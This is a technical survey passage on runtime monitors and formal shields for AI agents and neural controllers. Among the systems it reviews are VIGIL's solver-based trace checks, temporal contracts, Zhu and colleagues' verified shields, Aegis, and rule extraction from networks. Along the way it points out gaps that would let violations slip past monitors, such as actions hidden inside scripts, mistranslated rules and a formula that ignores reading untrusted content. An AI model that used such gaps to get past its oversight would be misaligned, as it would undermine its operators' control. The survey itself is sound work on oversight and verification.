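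Monitors that can suppress and insert actions can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt the agent. Suppose every payment needs a ledger entry, and the agent always pays first. A halting monitor has to forbid the payment, because the agent might stop before it writes the entry. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study monitors that can hold the payment back, report success to the agent, and release both actions once the agent writes the entry. They prove that such a monitor can enforce any renewal property, provided that a program can check the property on finite runs and that doing nothing is allowed. For a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the ledger rule if the agent records each payment before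 it makes the next.

The method can fail if payments overlap. If an agent always starts the next payment before recording the last one, there is never a point where every payment has its entry, so the monitor would hold everything back for ever. The monitor also cannot hold back some actions. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. A payment has the same problem if the ledger entry must include the bank's reference number. Tool-using agents mostly act on outside services, so they may gain less from this extra power than the theorem suggests.

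### Checking a recorded run with a solver

On a finite trace, a temporal rule reduces to a formula made of "and", "or" and "not". Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, use this to enforce the written rules that come with agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Take the rule that every payment needs an earlier approval for the same payee, and a trace with three events:

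1. approve, payee Ames
2. pay, payee Ames
3. pay, payee Bolt

VIGIL turns the trace into facts, such as "the payee of event 3 is Bolt", and writes one condition for each event. The condition for event 3 is

pay(3) → (approve(1) ∧ payee(1) = payee(3)) ∨ (approve(2) ∧ payee(2) = payee(3))

The formula no longer needs ∀ or ◆, because there are only two earlier events to check. An SMT solver then determines whether the facts and the conditions can all be true together. Here they cannot, because event 3 is a payment to Bolt, event 1 approves Ames, and event 2 is not an approval. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts, called a minimal unsatisfiable core. It contains only the condition for event 3, so VIGIL blocks that payment.

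In CEGIS, the solver searches all possible cases for a counterexample. In this method, the facts already fix every value, so the solver only evaluates a formula on one run. A verdict of "safe" therefore applies only to that run. The method also treats anything absent from the trace as not having happened, which is correct only if the trace is complete.

In the main test, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a skill's rules and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones. AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks its rules when the agent proposes a particular action, caught 34 and wrongly flagged 12. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec caught 290 violations to VIGIL's 298. More expressive rules therefore helped mainly where the violation depended on the history. The main test included only violations that the labellers could identify from the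 trace, so it can't measure how many violations don't show up there.

Two of VIGIL's errors illustrate its limits. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check. Neither step appeared as an event because both happened inside the script. In another run, the written rule covered only bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model that translates written rules into formal ones dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL blocked a harmless change to one appointment. The model translates the rules using the vocabulary of each run, so the formal rule that an auditor approved for one run may differ from the rule in the next. The operator can prevent this by storing the translation, which Li and colleagues suggest doing for speed.

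### Contracts with counts and amounts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) adds arithmetic to temporal rules. In one example, the agent must obtain approval before it makes a refund, and no refund may exceed $42, so the monitor blocks a $50 refund even if the agent has approval. The monitor keeps counts and amounts outside the formula and passes in only the results of comparisons, such as "at most two transfers so far". This keeps the formula small, so the computation per check does not grow with the length of the trace. Arithmetic also helps find rules that contradict each other, such as one that requires at most five calls and another that requires more than seven.

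A contract consists of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. If the service that issues authorisations fails, the monitor can report a broken assumption rather than a fault by the agent. Contracts can also contain obligations, such as "confirm every refund". An unmet obligation remains pending until the session ends, when the monitor reminds the agent and records a failure if no confirmation follows. As expected from Schneider's result, the monitor can detect the omission but can't force the agent to act.

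Formulas this short can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. One of the requirements that Xiao and colleagues list is that an agent that has read untrusted content needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. With U for "until" and the tool names written out, their formula is

(¬send U confirm) ∨ □¬send

The formula never mentions reading. An agent could get a confirmation, read an attacker's web page and then send a message, which satisfies the formula but breaks the requirement. A faithful version would be

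□(read → (¬send U confirm) ∨ □¬send)

### What the predicates leave out

A more powerful language does not help if the predicates omit the relevant fact. A rule depends on an event only through its predicates, so it must treat two events alike if every predicate has the same value on both. Such events belong to the same cell.

Suppose one cell contains 100 unconfirmed requests for small payments to known suppliers. Of these, 90 are safe, and 10 follow forged emails that changed the supplier's bank account. A rule that permits the cell makes 10 errors, and a rule that blocks it makes 90. Blocking at random does not help either. If the rule blocks each request with probability q, the expected number of errors is 90q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 80q, which is never below 10. Over all cells, the minimum number of errors is the sum of the smaller counts. (Permitting is not necessarily the better choice.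 If a stolen payment costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm, blocking the cell is cheaper.)

The limit also applies to histories. Each temporal operator combines truth values from the steps of a trace, so whether a formula holds depends only on the sequence of predicate values and any times and data the language can use. Two traces that match in all of these satisfy the same formulas.

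CEGIS can fail because a safe and an unsafe counterexample fall in the same cell. The engineer can then compare the two and look for the missing predicate, which in this case is "account number unchanged since the last payment".

A predicate can also fail to cover everything its name suggests. Schneider discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the predicate "Send" covers every way of sending a message, including ways deep in the system. VIGIL missed the archive script for a similar reason. Its recall, the share of violations it caught, fell from 95.8% to 63.9% when Li and colleagues removed the step that extracts command arguments.

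### When the rule exists but is too long

Even when the predicates are sufficient, the shortest correct rule may be unreadable. The standard example is parity. Suppose a rule must block a request if an odd number of ten warning signs are present, and the rule is a decision tree that tests one sign at a time. If a path skipped one of the signs, changing that sign would change the correct answer but not the tree's answer. Every path must therefore test all ten signs, so the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. With 20 signs it needs more than a million. A two-state machine can compute the same rule by switching state each time it reads a warning sign that is present.

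Many safety rules involve thresholds. The rule "Block if at least five of the ten warning signs are present" takes one line in a language that supports counting. Written as a list of alternatives, each a set of signs joined by "and", the same rule needs 252 alternatives, one for each way of choosing five signs from ten.

This problem also has a geometric form in controllers. Suppose a car should brake when its speed plus its closeness to an obstacle exceeds 1, with both scaled from 0 to 1. The boundary is a slanted line across a square. A decision tree that tests speed and closeness separately can only divide the square into rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, so it approximates the line with a staircase.

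A tree that divides the unit square into L rectangles, one per leaf, is wrong on an area of at least 1/(2L). If the line crosses a rectangle over a width w, the rectangle contains a w × w square that the line cuts in half. The tree gives one answer for the whole rectangle, so it is wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The widths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when every width is 1/L, which gives the bound. If all points in the unit square are equally likely, an error of 1% requires at least 50 leaves and an error of 0.1% at least 500. The single test "speed + closeness > 1" matches the boundary exactly, which no finite tree of this kind can do.

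### Adding predicates, and what that does to auditability

The natural way to address all these limits is to add predicates. "At least five warning signs", "speed + closeness > 1" and "account number unchanged" each make a short and correct rule possible. If the engineer fixes the new predicate in advance, the sample needed for 1% error grows by only ln 3 / 0.01, or about 110 cases, because the predicate triples the number of conjunctions.

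However, the reply defeats the purpose when taken to its extreme. Suppose the predicate "unsafe" is the output of a neural network trained to recognise unsafe payments. "Block if unsafe" is then a one-line rule that is as expressive as the network and just as hard to audit. A weighted sum of two measurements is easy to understand, but it becomes harder to audit as measurements are added, and with 200 it is much like a single artificial neuron. The length of a rule is therefore poor evidence of auditability unless people can also check its predicates.

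The predicate "account number unchanged since the last payment" does well on this test because a reader knows what it means, can predict its value from two records, and can find errors by comparing those records with the bank's. A learned predicate called "deceives" is easy to read only because "deceive" is a familiar word. The reader can predict its value only where the classifier agrees with the reader's judgement. To measure how often the classifier is wrong, someone has to label messages as deceptive or not.

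Suppose the rule "block if the message deceives" relies on a classifier that catches 95% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1 message in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of 100,000 messages the rule correctly blocks 95 and wrongly blocks 4,995. Fewer than 2% of the blocked messages are deceptive, which a reader could not tell from the rule's wording. A classifier also can't make up for information it doesn't receive, as happened with the nine models that judged one run at a time.

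Learned predicates can still be useful if the rule limits what their errors can do. The firm could permit a payment only if rule 4 permits it and a fraud classifier does not flag it. The classifier can then block good payments, but it can never release a payment that rule 4 would block, even if an attacker fools it completely. An auditor can check rule 4 row by row and measure the classifier's false alarms separately. If the firm instead permitted any payment that either rule 4 or the classifier approved, a single mistake by the classifier could release a bad payment.

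## Experiments with neural controllers and a formal verifier

A verifier can prove that a rule holds in every case only if it has equations for how the agent's actions change its environment. Engineers have long had such equations for pendulums, carts and cars, so neural controllers for these systems are a good place to test the synthesis loop with a formal proof. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to 15 simulated systems. The loop writes a short program that is provably safe under the equations, and the program then serves as a shield for the network.

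### From a network to a proved program

Zhu and colleagues never look inside the neural policy. They use it as an oracle, which means that they feed in states and record the actions that come out. The engineer supplies the equations of motion, the start states, the unsafe states and a program sketch. The sketch is a weighted sum of the state variables x₁ to xₙ (angles, speeds and so on), with unknown weights θ:

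a = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

The loop then works as follows.

1. The proposer sets every weight to zero, runs the program in simulation and tries small random changes to the weights. It moves them in the direction that brings the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
2. The verifier looks for an inductive invariant of the form E ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial in the state variables. E must be positive on every unsafe state and zero or negative on every start state, and no step of the program may increase it.
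3. If the verifier finds no such polynomial, the loop halves the radius of the region of start states it is considering and goes back to step 1.
4. If the verifier finds one, an SMT solver looks for a start state outside the invariant. This state is the counterexample, and the loop writes another program for the region around it.
5. When the invariants together contain every start state, the loop stops.

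The conditions in step 2 prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. E starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can't reach a state where E is positive, and E is positive in every unsafe state. The finished program has one branch for each invariant, and each branch uses the weights that the verifier proved safe for that region.

A counterexample in this loop is a start state that the verifier has not proved safe. The state may still be safe, because the verifier can fail when no polynomial of the chosen degree fits. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the loop may never stop, since the region in step 3 can keep shrinking.

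At run time, the shield uses the equations to predict where the unverified network's action would lead. If the predicted state lies inside an invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the program's action, which is certain to keep the system inside.

### The Duffing oscillator, worked through

The Duffing oscillator behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity y, and the controller applies a push a:

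dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The weight may start anywhere with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. It is safe as long as x and y both stay between −5 and 5.

Zhu and colleagues' loop first sampled the start state (−0.46, −0.36) and found a program that it could prove for a region around it:

a = 0.39x − 1.41y

Putting this into the second equation gives dy/dt = −2.01y − 0.61x − x³. An engineer can see that the program more than triples the friction and slightly weakens the spring near the centre. The invariant is harder to understand because it is a polynomial condition with 12 terms, 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + … + 53.7y² − 680 ≤ 0.

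The solver then returned the start state (2.249, 2). The first invariant doesn't contain this state, because its polynomial is about 1,129 there. For the surrounding region, the loop found a = 0.88x − 2.34y, which adds even more friction, and a second invariant. The second polynomial is about −164 at the counterexample, so the second invariant contains it. The second program would not have been enough alone, because its polynomial is about 105 at the corner (−2.5, 2), where the first polynomial is about −62. Together the two invariants contain all the start states, so the loop stopped.

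Anyone with a calculator can check whether a given state satisfies these conditions, but checking that no step ever increases E takes a solver. The polynomial also determines when the shield blocks the network, so an auditor who wants to know what the shield forbids has to read the polynomial. The short program only gives the replacement action.

The number of terms in a polynomial grows quickly with the number of state variables. Zhu and colleagues allowed every term up to degree four, which gives (n+4)(n+3)(n+2)(n+1)/24 possible coefficients for n variables. That is 15 for two variables, 70 for four and 7,315 for eighteen. By comparison, the program for eighteen variables needs at most 19 numbers.

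### What the shields did in simulation

Zhu and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. In seven of the 15 systems the bare network never failed and the shield never intervened, so those tests say little about safety. These are the results for the other eight:

| System | State variables | Failed runs, bare network | Shield interventions | Added running time | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
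| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 67 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 998 s |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 185 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 183 s |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 609 s |
| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 1,217 s |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 618 s |

The shields prevented all of these failures. They also intervened rarely. Even on the filtered oscillator, the shield intervened in only 93,703 of the 5 million decisions made over 1,000 runs, or less than 2%. About 74% of those interventions stopped an unsafe action, and the rest were false positives. In the 8-car platoon, the network often repeated its mistake on the next step, so the shield had to correct it several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle.

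The results also favour shielding the network over replacing it with the program. The cart-pole, a cart that has to balance a pole, took an average of 1,913 steps to settle under the program alone and 681 under the shielded network. The self-driving car took 514 steps under the program and 146 under the shielded network.

Allowing invariants of higher degree made the shield intervene less often but required more computation. In a separate test on the pendulum, the verifier found no invariant of degree two within two hours. The shield intervened 40,542 times with degree four and 30,787 times with degree eight. For the self-driving car, going from degree four to eight raised the added running time from 7% to 27%, and for the 8-car platoon the verifier found no invariant of degree eight in the time allowed.

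### Aegis: a cheaper shield with a tuned threshold

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the polynomial with a much simpler test. Its system, Aegis, computes a command K as a linear function of the state and compares it with the network's command c. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, the shield uses K; otherwise it uses c. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the complete shield computes K = −1.91η + 0.99ω and uses it in place of c if |c − K| > 0.22.

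Aegis first estimates a linear model of the environment by slightly changing the state and the command and measuring the effect. A standard formula from control theory gives the initial program. The verifier then calculates all the states from which this program stays safe forever in the linear model, and any start state outside that set is a counterexample. In the pendulum example, the initial program did not cover the start state of 20° and 20° per second. Aegis adjusted the weights and checked again until every start state was covered.

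Aegis sets the threshold λ using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for quantities that are slow to measure. The method builds a statistical estimate from the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. For each candidate λ, Aegis runs the network and the shield together in simulation and counts safety violations and unnecessary interventions.

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the older method on eight systems. The averages were:

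| | Bare network | Zhu and colleagues' shield | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, per 1,000 | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | none | 473 | 313 |
| Added running time | none | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Added memory | none | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Synthesis time | none | 337 s | 112 s |

Aegis has less overhead on every measure, and its rule is short enough to apply by hand. But its proof covers less, because the verifier only proves that the linear program is safe when it controls the system all the time. In practice, the network has control whenever its command is within λ of the program's, and small differences could add up over many steps until the system reaches a state that the proof doesn't cover. Zhu and colleagues' shield prevents this by checking each predicted state against the invariant.

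The evidence that λ is small enough therefore comes from simulation. By the bound for a fixed rule, 1,000 independent runs without a violation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of runs would contain one. When Shi and colleagues picked the threshold λ at random, they counted 117 violations per 1,000 runs, more than with no shield. A verifier could treat the difference between the two commands as a disturbance of up to λ and prove the program safe against it, but Aegis has no such step.

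Even with fewer interventions, the networks performed worse with Aegis than on their own. They took 23.6 steps on average to settle with Aegis and 13.3 on their own, while the linear programs took 25.1.

### Using counterexamples to repair the network

Engineers can also use counterexamples directly in the network's training, without writing any rules. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, searched for failures by varying start positions, masses, forces and similar conditions over 200 simulated runs. They then trained a second network to avoid each failure, starting from the states just before it. Small training updates moved the original network towards those corrected actions and left the rest of its behaviour mostly unchanged.

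Before the repair, the search found an average of 174 failures for a cart-pole, 41 for a two-legged walker and 41 for a lunar lander. Another search after the repair found none for these three systems. The result for a fourth system, a pendulum, is unclear because the text reports no remaining failures but the results table lists 89. The walker has 24 state variables, more than any system in Zhu and colleagues' table. However, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's verifier only runs tests, and they acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee.

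Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, point out that if the repair loop uses a complete verifier and stops, the resulting network is safe, but the loop may not stop. To avoid simulating every small change to the network, they propose a safety critic, a second network that predicts how close a run will come to an unsafe state. Because the critic can be wrong, the loop has to repair it too. The loop also has to keep training the critic on old failures, since otherwise the network could return to its original behaviour and the cycle would repeat forever. Boetius and Leue leave experiments to later work.

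After a repair, the network's new weights are as unreadable as the old ones. An auditor can read the safety requirement and the list of failed runs, and can replay those runs on the new network as a useful regression test. But this does not give the auditor a general statement of what the network will not do.

### Choosing predicates to prove the network safe

A verifier can instead prove the network itself safe if it can reduce the number of states. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) do this in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* with simple predicates such as "x is at least 7". They group all states that satisfy the same predicates into one abstract state. The abstract model has a step from one abstract state to another if the network would go from at least one real state in the first to a real state in the second.

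As in Clarke and colleagues' method, a safe abstract model proves the real system safe, but an unsafe path in the model may be spurious. The network adds a new source of spurious paths. Suppose an abstract state contains some states where the network moves block A and others where it moves block B. An unsafe path may require moving A, but the network would move B in the state the path actually reaches. The method compares this state with one where the network does move A, adds a predicate that separates them, such as "x is less than 4", and rebuilds the model. An earlier version from 2022 needed people to supply the predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised this, along with the need for full access to the network and a formal model of the task.

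Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 networks on planning puzzles, each with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Within 12 hours per network, their verifier proved 14 safe, found real unsafe paths for six and left seven undecided. nuXmv, a general verification tool they used for comparison, proved none of them safe. Most runs reached a practical limit at around 80 predicates, although two proofs used more than 120.

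Each of these predicates is easy to understand. Together they record the distinctions that the verifier needed for its proof, but they are not a safety rule, because they don't show which actions the network avoids or why. An auditor can read the start condition, the unsafe condition and the model of the puzzle, but must trust the tool for the rest. However, the proof covers the network's own decisions, so no shield is necessary as long as the model of the puzzle is right.

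### What work since 2025 has added

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) repairs a controller that people can read. The controller is a decision tree that tests one state variable at a time and ends in an action. It runs without a neural network. To verify the tree, the method starts with a box containing all start states, cuts the box along the tree's tests and moves each piece according to its action. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The calculated boxes are slightly too large, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but "unsafe" can be a false alarm.

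When a box reaches an unsafe state, it is usually too late to avoid it. The method therefore goes back several steps (ten on the cart-pole) and starts half of the new training episodes from there. On the mountain car, which has to build up speed to climb a hill, none of the 12 original trees passed. After retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start state. Without the counterexamples, 46 of 60 did, so the counterexamples helped, but most of the improvement came from further training with a proof check after each round.

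The cart-pole was harder. The average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 without counterexamples, but no tree reached the full 200. In most runs the verifier ran out of memory. The trees also got worse at the task, with the average score falling from 496 to 423 out of 500.

A proof is worth the effort because tests can miss rare failures. König and colleagues found 12 failures among 100 million sampled start states for a cart-pole tree with a nearly perfect average score. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure.

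The mountain car has only two state variables and the cart-pole only four. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues had already proved linear programs safe over an unlimited time horizon for a system with 18 variables. The difference comes mainly from the rule language. Each test in a tree can cut a box in two at every step, so the number of pieces grows quickly, while a linear program has no such cuts. A tree of depth seven, like some that König and colleagues verified, can also have up to 128 leaves, which is a lot for an auditor to read.

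Methods that handle more variables tend to give up some of the proof or readability. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier shield method that works with hundreds of dimensions but occasionally lets unsafe commands through. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), the most mature verification tools only check whether a network chooses an unsafe action in a given state, not what happens afterwards. Such a tool would not keep Könighofer and colleagues' drone out of the cell with no safe move. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) builds a safety barrier from many checks of this kind. Its search for unsafe regions is probabilistic and designed to err on the side of marking safe regions as unsafe.

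Other recent work replaces the polynomial with a neural network. Older methods calculated the safe region on a grid, which Zhu and colleagues considered practical only up to about five dimensions. With 100 points per variable, a grid for five variables has 10¹⁰ points and one for 18 has 10³⁶. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) avoids the grid by training a network to mark the safe region, and a verifier then checks the network's conditions. This could extend proofs to systems for which nobody can derive a formula. But the rule for when the shield intervenes is then another set of weights, which is even harder for an auditor to read than Zhu and colleagues' polynomials.

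The verifier in the same work checks the certificate on a learned neural approximation of how the system moves under a backup controller, so the proof applies to the real system only if the approximation is accurate enough near the edge of the safe region. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) describes a filter that needs no model of the dynamics while it runs. Its certificates were formally verified on four standard benchmarks, though any proof about future states still has to assume something about how actions lead to them.

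Verification is also harder for controllers that take camera images as input. The controllers verified by Zhu, Shi, König and their colleagues all receive a short list of measurements, and Shi and colleagues leave images and video to future work. A small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values, so a polynomial of degree four in those values could have about 100 trillion coefficients. The property to be verified is also a problem, because "The pole leans less than 30°" describes an angle, and the verifier would need a model of how every angle can look to the camera in order to apply it to pixels.

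### When the world departs from the model

The main objection to all these proofs is that they hold only for the modelled environment. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum equations, for example, are approximate. They replaced the exact expressions with polynomials and treated time as a series of short steps, a method they note can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems.

Another experiment tested a change in the environment by making the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier. The unshielded network then failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. The loop produced a new shield in 581 seconds, and this shield prevented the failures. Replacing the shield was much quicker than retraining, since training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. But the loop was given the new mass, and in a deployed system someone would first have to notice that the mass had changed.

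Zhu and colleagues prove the program safe for a range of disturbances by adding an unknown term d to the equations and requiring the invariant to hold for every value of d within fixed bounds. In their lane-keeping test, d represents the curvature of the road.

A simple hypothetical case shows what this costs. A drone is at distance x from the centre of a corridor. The backup program steers it towards the centre, and the wind d pushes it sideways:

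next x = 0.9x + 0.1d

Suppose the wind is never stronger than 1 in either direction. If x is between −1 and 1, the next x is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in absolute value, so this range is an inductive invariant. The shield can accept the network's action only if the predicted position without wind is within 0.9 of the centre, because a gust could add another 0.1. Stronger assumed winds require a wider corridor or more interventions, and if the walls are at 1.2, the program cannot be proved safe for winds above 1.2.

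The bounds also need evidence. Zhu and colleagues assume that engineers can estimate them at run time by fitting a normal distribution to the observed disturbances. But a normal distribution has no maximum. If the engineer sets the bounds at three standard deviations, about 0.27% of disturbances will exceed them, or around 13 in a run of 5,000 steps. A disturbance outside the bounds need not cause a failure, but the proof no longer covers the run.

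Another reply is to check the model while the system runs. The shield already predicts the next state, so it can compare each prediction with the sensor readings. If the predicted position without wind is 0.80 and the drone ends up at 0.95, the wind must have been 1.5, and the proof's assumption has failed. The check detects the failure one step late. Starting from x = 1 with a steady wind of 1.5, the drone moves to 1.05, 1.10, 1.14 and 1.17, and passes the wall at 1.2 on the fifth step. A monitor that raises the alarm after the first step leaves four steps to land the drone or do something else that doesn't depend on the failed assumption.

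*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists similar requirements for safe switching: a region from which recovery is possible, enough time for delays in sensing and switching, and rules for handing control back. A run-time check can reveal a wrong model only in the states the system visits, so it may not reveal the power line missing from the drone's map until the drone hits it.

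## Experiments in extracting rules from trained networks

Zhu and colleagues could prove their programs safe because an engineer had supplied equations of motion. Rule extraction usually starts with only a trained network and a simulator to run it in. The aim is to produce a decision tree, program or automaton that behaves like the network, so a counterexample is a state or input on which the two disagree. Three methods from 2017 and 2018 cover the main forms the extracted object can take.

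### Decision trees that learn from their own mistakes

The obvious approach is to record the network's actions and fit a tree to the records. This tends to fail, because the tree makes a small mistake, reaches a state that the network never visits, and has no example to guide it there. An older algorithm, DAGGER, solves this by collecting examples from the student's own runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it into an algorithm called VIPER:

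1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states, and add the pairs to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where the worst action would cost the most reward.
4. Fit a tree to this training set and return to step 1.
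5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

Step 3 is the new part. When a pole is about to fall, the wrong push forfeits all later reward, but an upright pole will survive either push. VIPER therefore concentrates the tree's tests on the states where a mistake would lose the most reward. In the Atari game Pong, it needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20, so gaining the last point took about six times as many nodes. The tree also had an easier input than the network, because it received measurements such as the ball's position and speed, while the network received the screen image.

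### Searching for a program with a neural teacher

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for short programs that drive a simulated racing car. Their sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, which react to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. The search finds the switching conditions and the numerical parameters.

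1. Train a network to drive, and record the sensor readings and its actions over a lap.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate these actions, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and add the network's preferred action at every moment of that lap to the records.
4. Try programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and keep the one whose actions are closest to the network's.
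5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Without step 3, the search found no program that could finish the race within its twelve-hour limit.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration with only two of the 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on the simulator's scale), and otherwise for 0.40. The same three constants determine how strongly it reacts in both cases. A reader can see that the car eases off slightly when it leaves the centre. Verma and colleagues also proved that the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 between steps if the engine speed has barely changed. This guarantees smoothness but doesn't rule out a crash.

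Both groups reported reward rather than fidelity:

| Task | Extracted object | Network's reward | Extracted object's reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | tree, 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | none |
| Simplified Pong | tree, 31 nodes | 250 | 250 | none |
| Atari Pong | tree, 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | none |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 | 4% |
| Racing, easier track | program, at most five nested conditions | 118.39 | 115.32 | 3% |
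| Racing, harder track | program, at most five nested conditions | 71.23 | 54.91 | 23% |

On the harder track, the program took 2 minutes 39 seconds per lap and the network 1 minute 50.

### Automata from questions and counterexamples

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it uses a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) obtained such automata from networks with L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample.

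Take a hypothetical network that accepts a trace if no payment comes before the first approval.

1. L* finds that the network accepts the empty trace and "approve", but rejects "pay", "pay, approve" and "pay, pay".
2. Two states, "fine" and "violated", are enough to explain these answers. In this automaton every payment leads to "violated".
3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "approve, pay", which the network accepts.
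4. L* now checks what happens when "pay" follows each trace. The network rejects "pay" but accepts "approve, pay", so L* splits "fine" into "nothing approved yet" and "approved". The automaton with three states is correct.

*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a machine-checked proof of the algorithm, which relies on a teacher that can answer membership and equivalence queries. When the teacher is a trained network, a membership query can be answered by running the network on the sequence. Equivalence queries are harder because the network and the proposed automaton would have to be compared on infinitely many sequences.

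Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by sorting the network's possible internal states into a few groups, which produces a second, cruder automaton. When the two automata disagree on a sequence, the method checks which one matches the network's output. If the automaton from L* is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the cruder automaton is wrong, the method splits one of the groups, much as Clarke and colleagues split the merged states of a chip design. The loop stops when the automata agree, although both could still differ from the network.

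The method recovered seven simple benchmark languages in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and extraction produced exactly the right automaton for 36 of them. In one group of nine networks, trained on languages that need ten states, eight of the automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On average, these automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences, some of which were 1,000 symbols long. The networks only classify sequences and earn no reward, so the experiments did not test whether extraction reduces reward.

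The counterexamples may be more useful to an auditor than the automata. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The method found in 1.6 seconds that the network wrongly accepted "25.net", while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Extraction never produced a usable description of this network. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. A network that has learned something messy may have no short description.

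Later work has relaxed some of the original conditions. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) handle inputs from very large or infinite alphabets, such as lists of decimal numbers, and learn from recorded runs instead of queries. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses a variant of L* to learn a state machine from recordings of a robot's camera images and movements. Researchers have also studied extraction from transformers, the networks behind current language models; *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites *Automata Extraction from Transformers*.

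A language agent would still be difficult to use as the teacher for L*. Its inputs are free text, so someone must first choose a small set of event types as the alphabet. It may also give different answers to the same question, and Weiss and colleagues note that L* does not tolerate noise.

### Ten rules for Mario

Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues extracted an ordered list of rules from a network that plays a level of a Mario game (*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, 2021). The network's 2,400 inputs describe the 10 by 10 squares around Mario, and it chooses among six actions. When the network gave two actions nearly the same probability, the rule learner could choose whichever made the list simpler. Ten rules were enough to summarise 50 recorded games. One rule is to move right if there is a brick in one particular square and a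 red coin in another.

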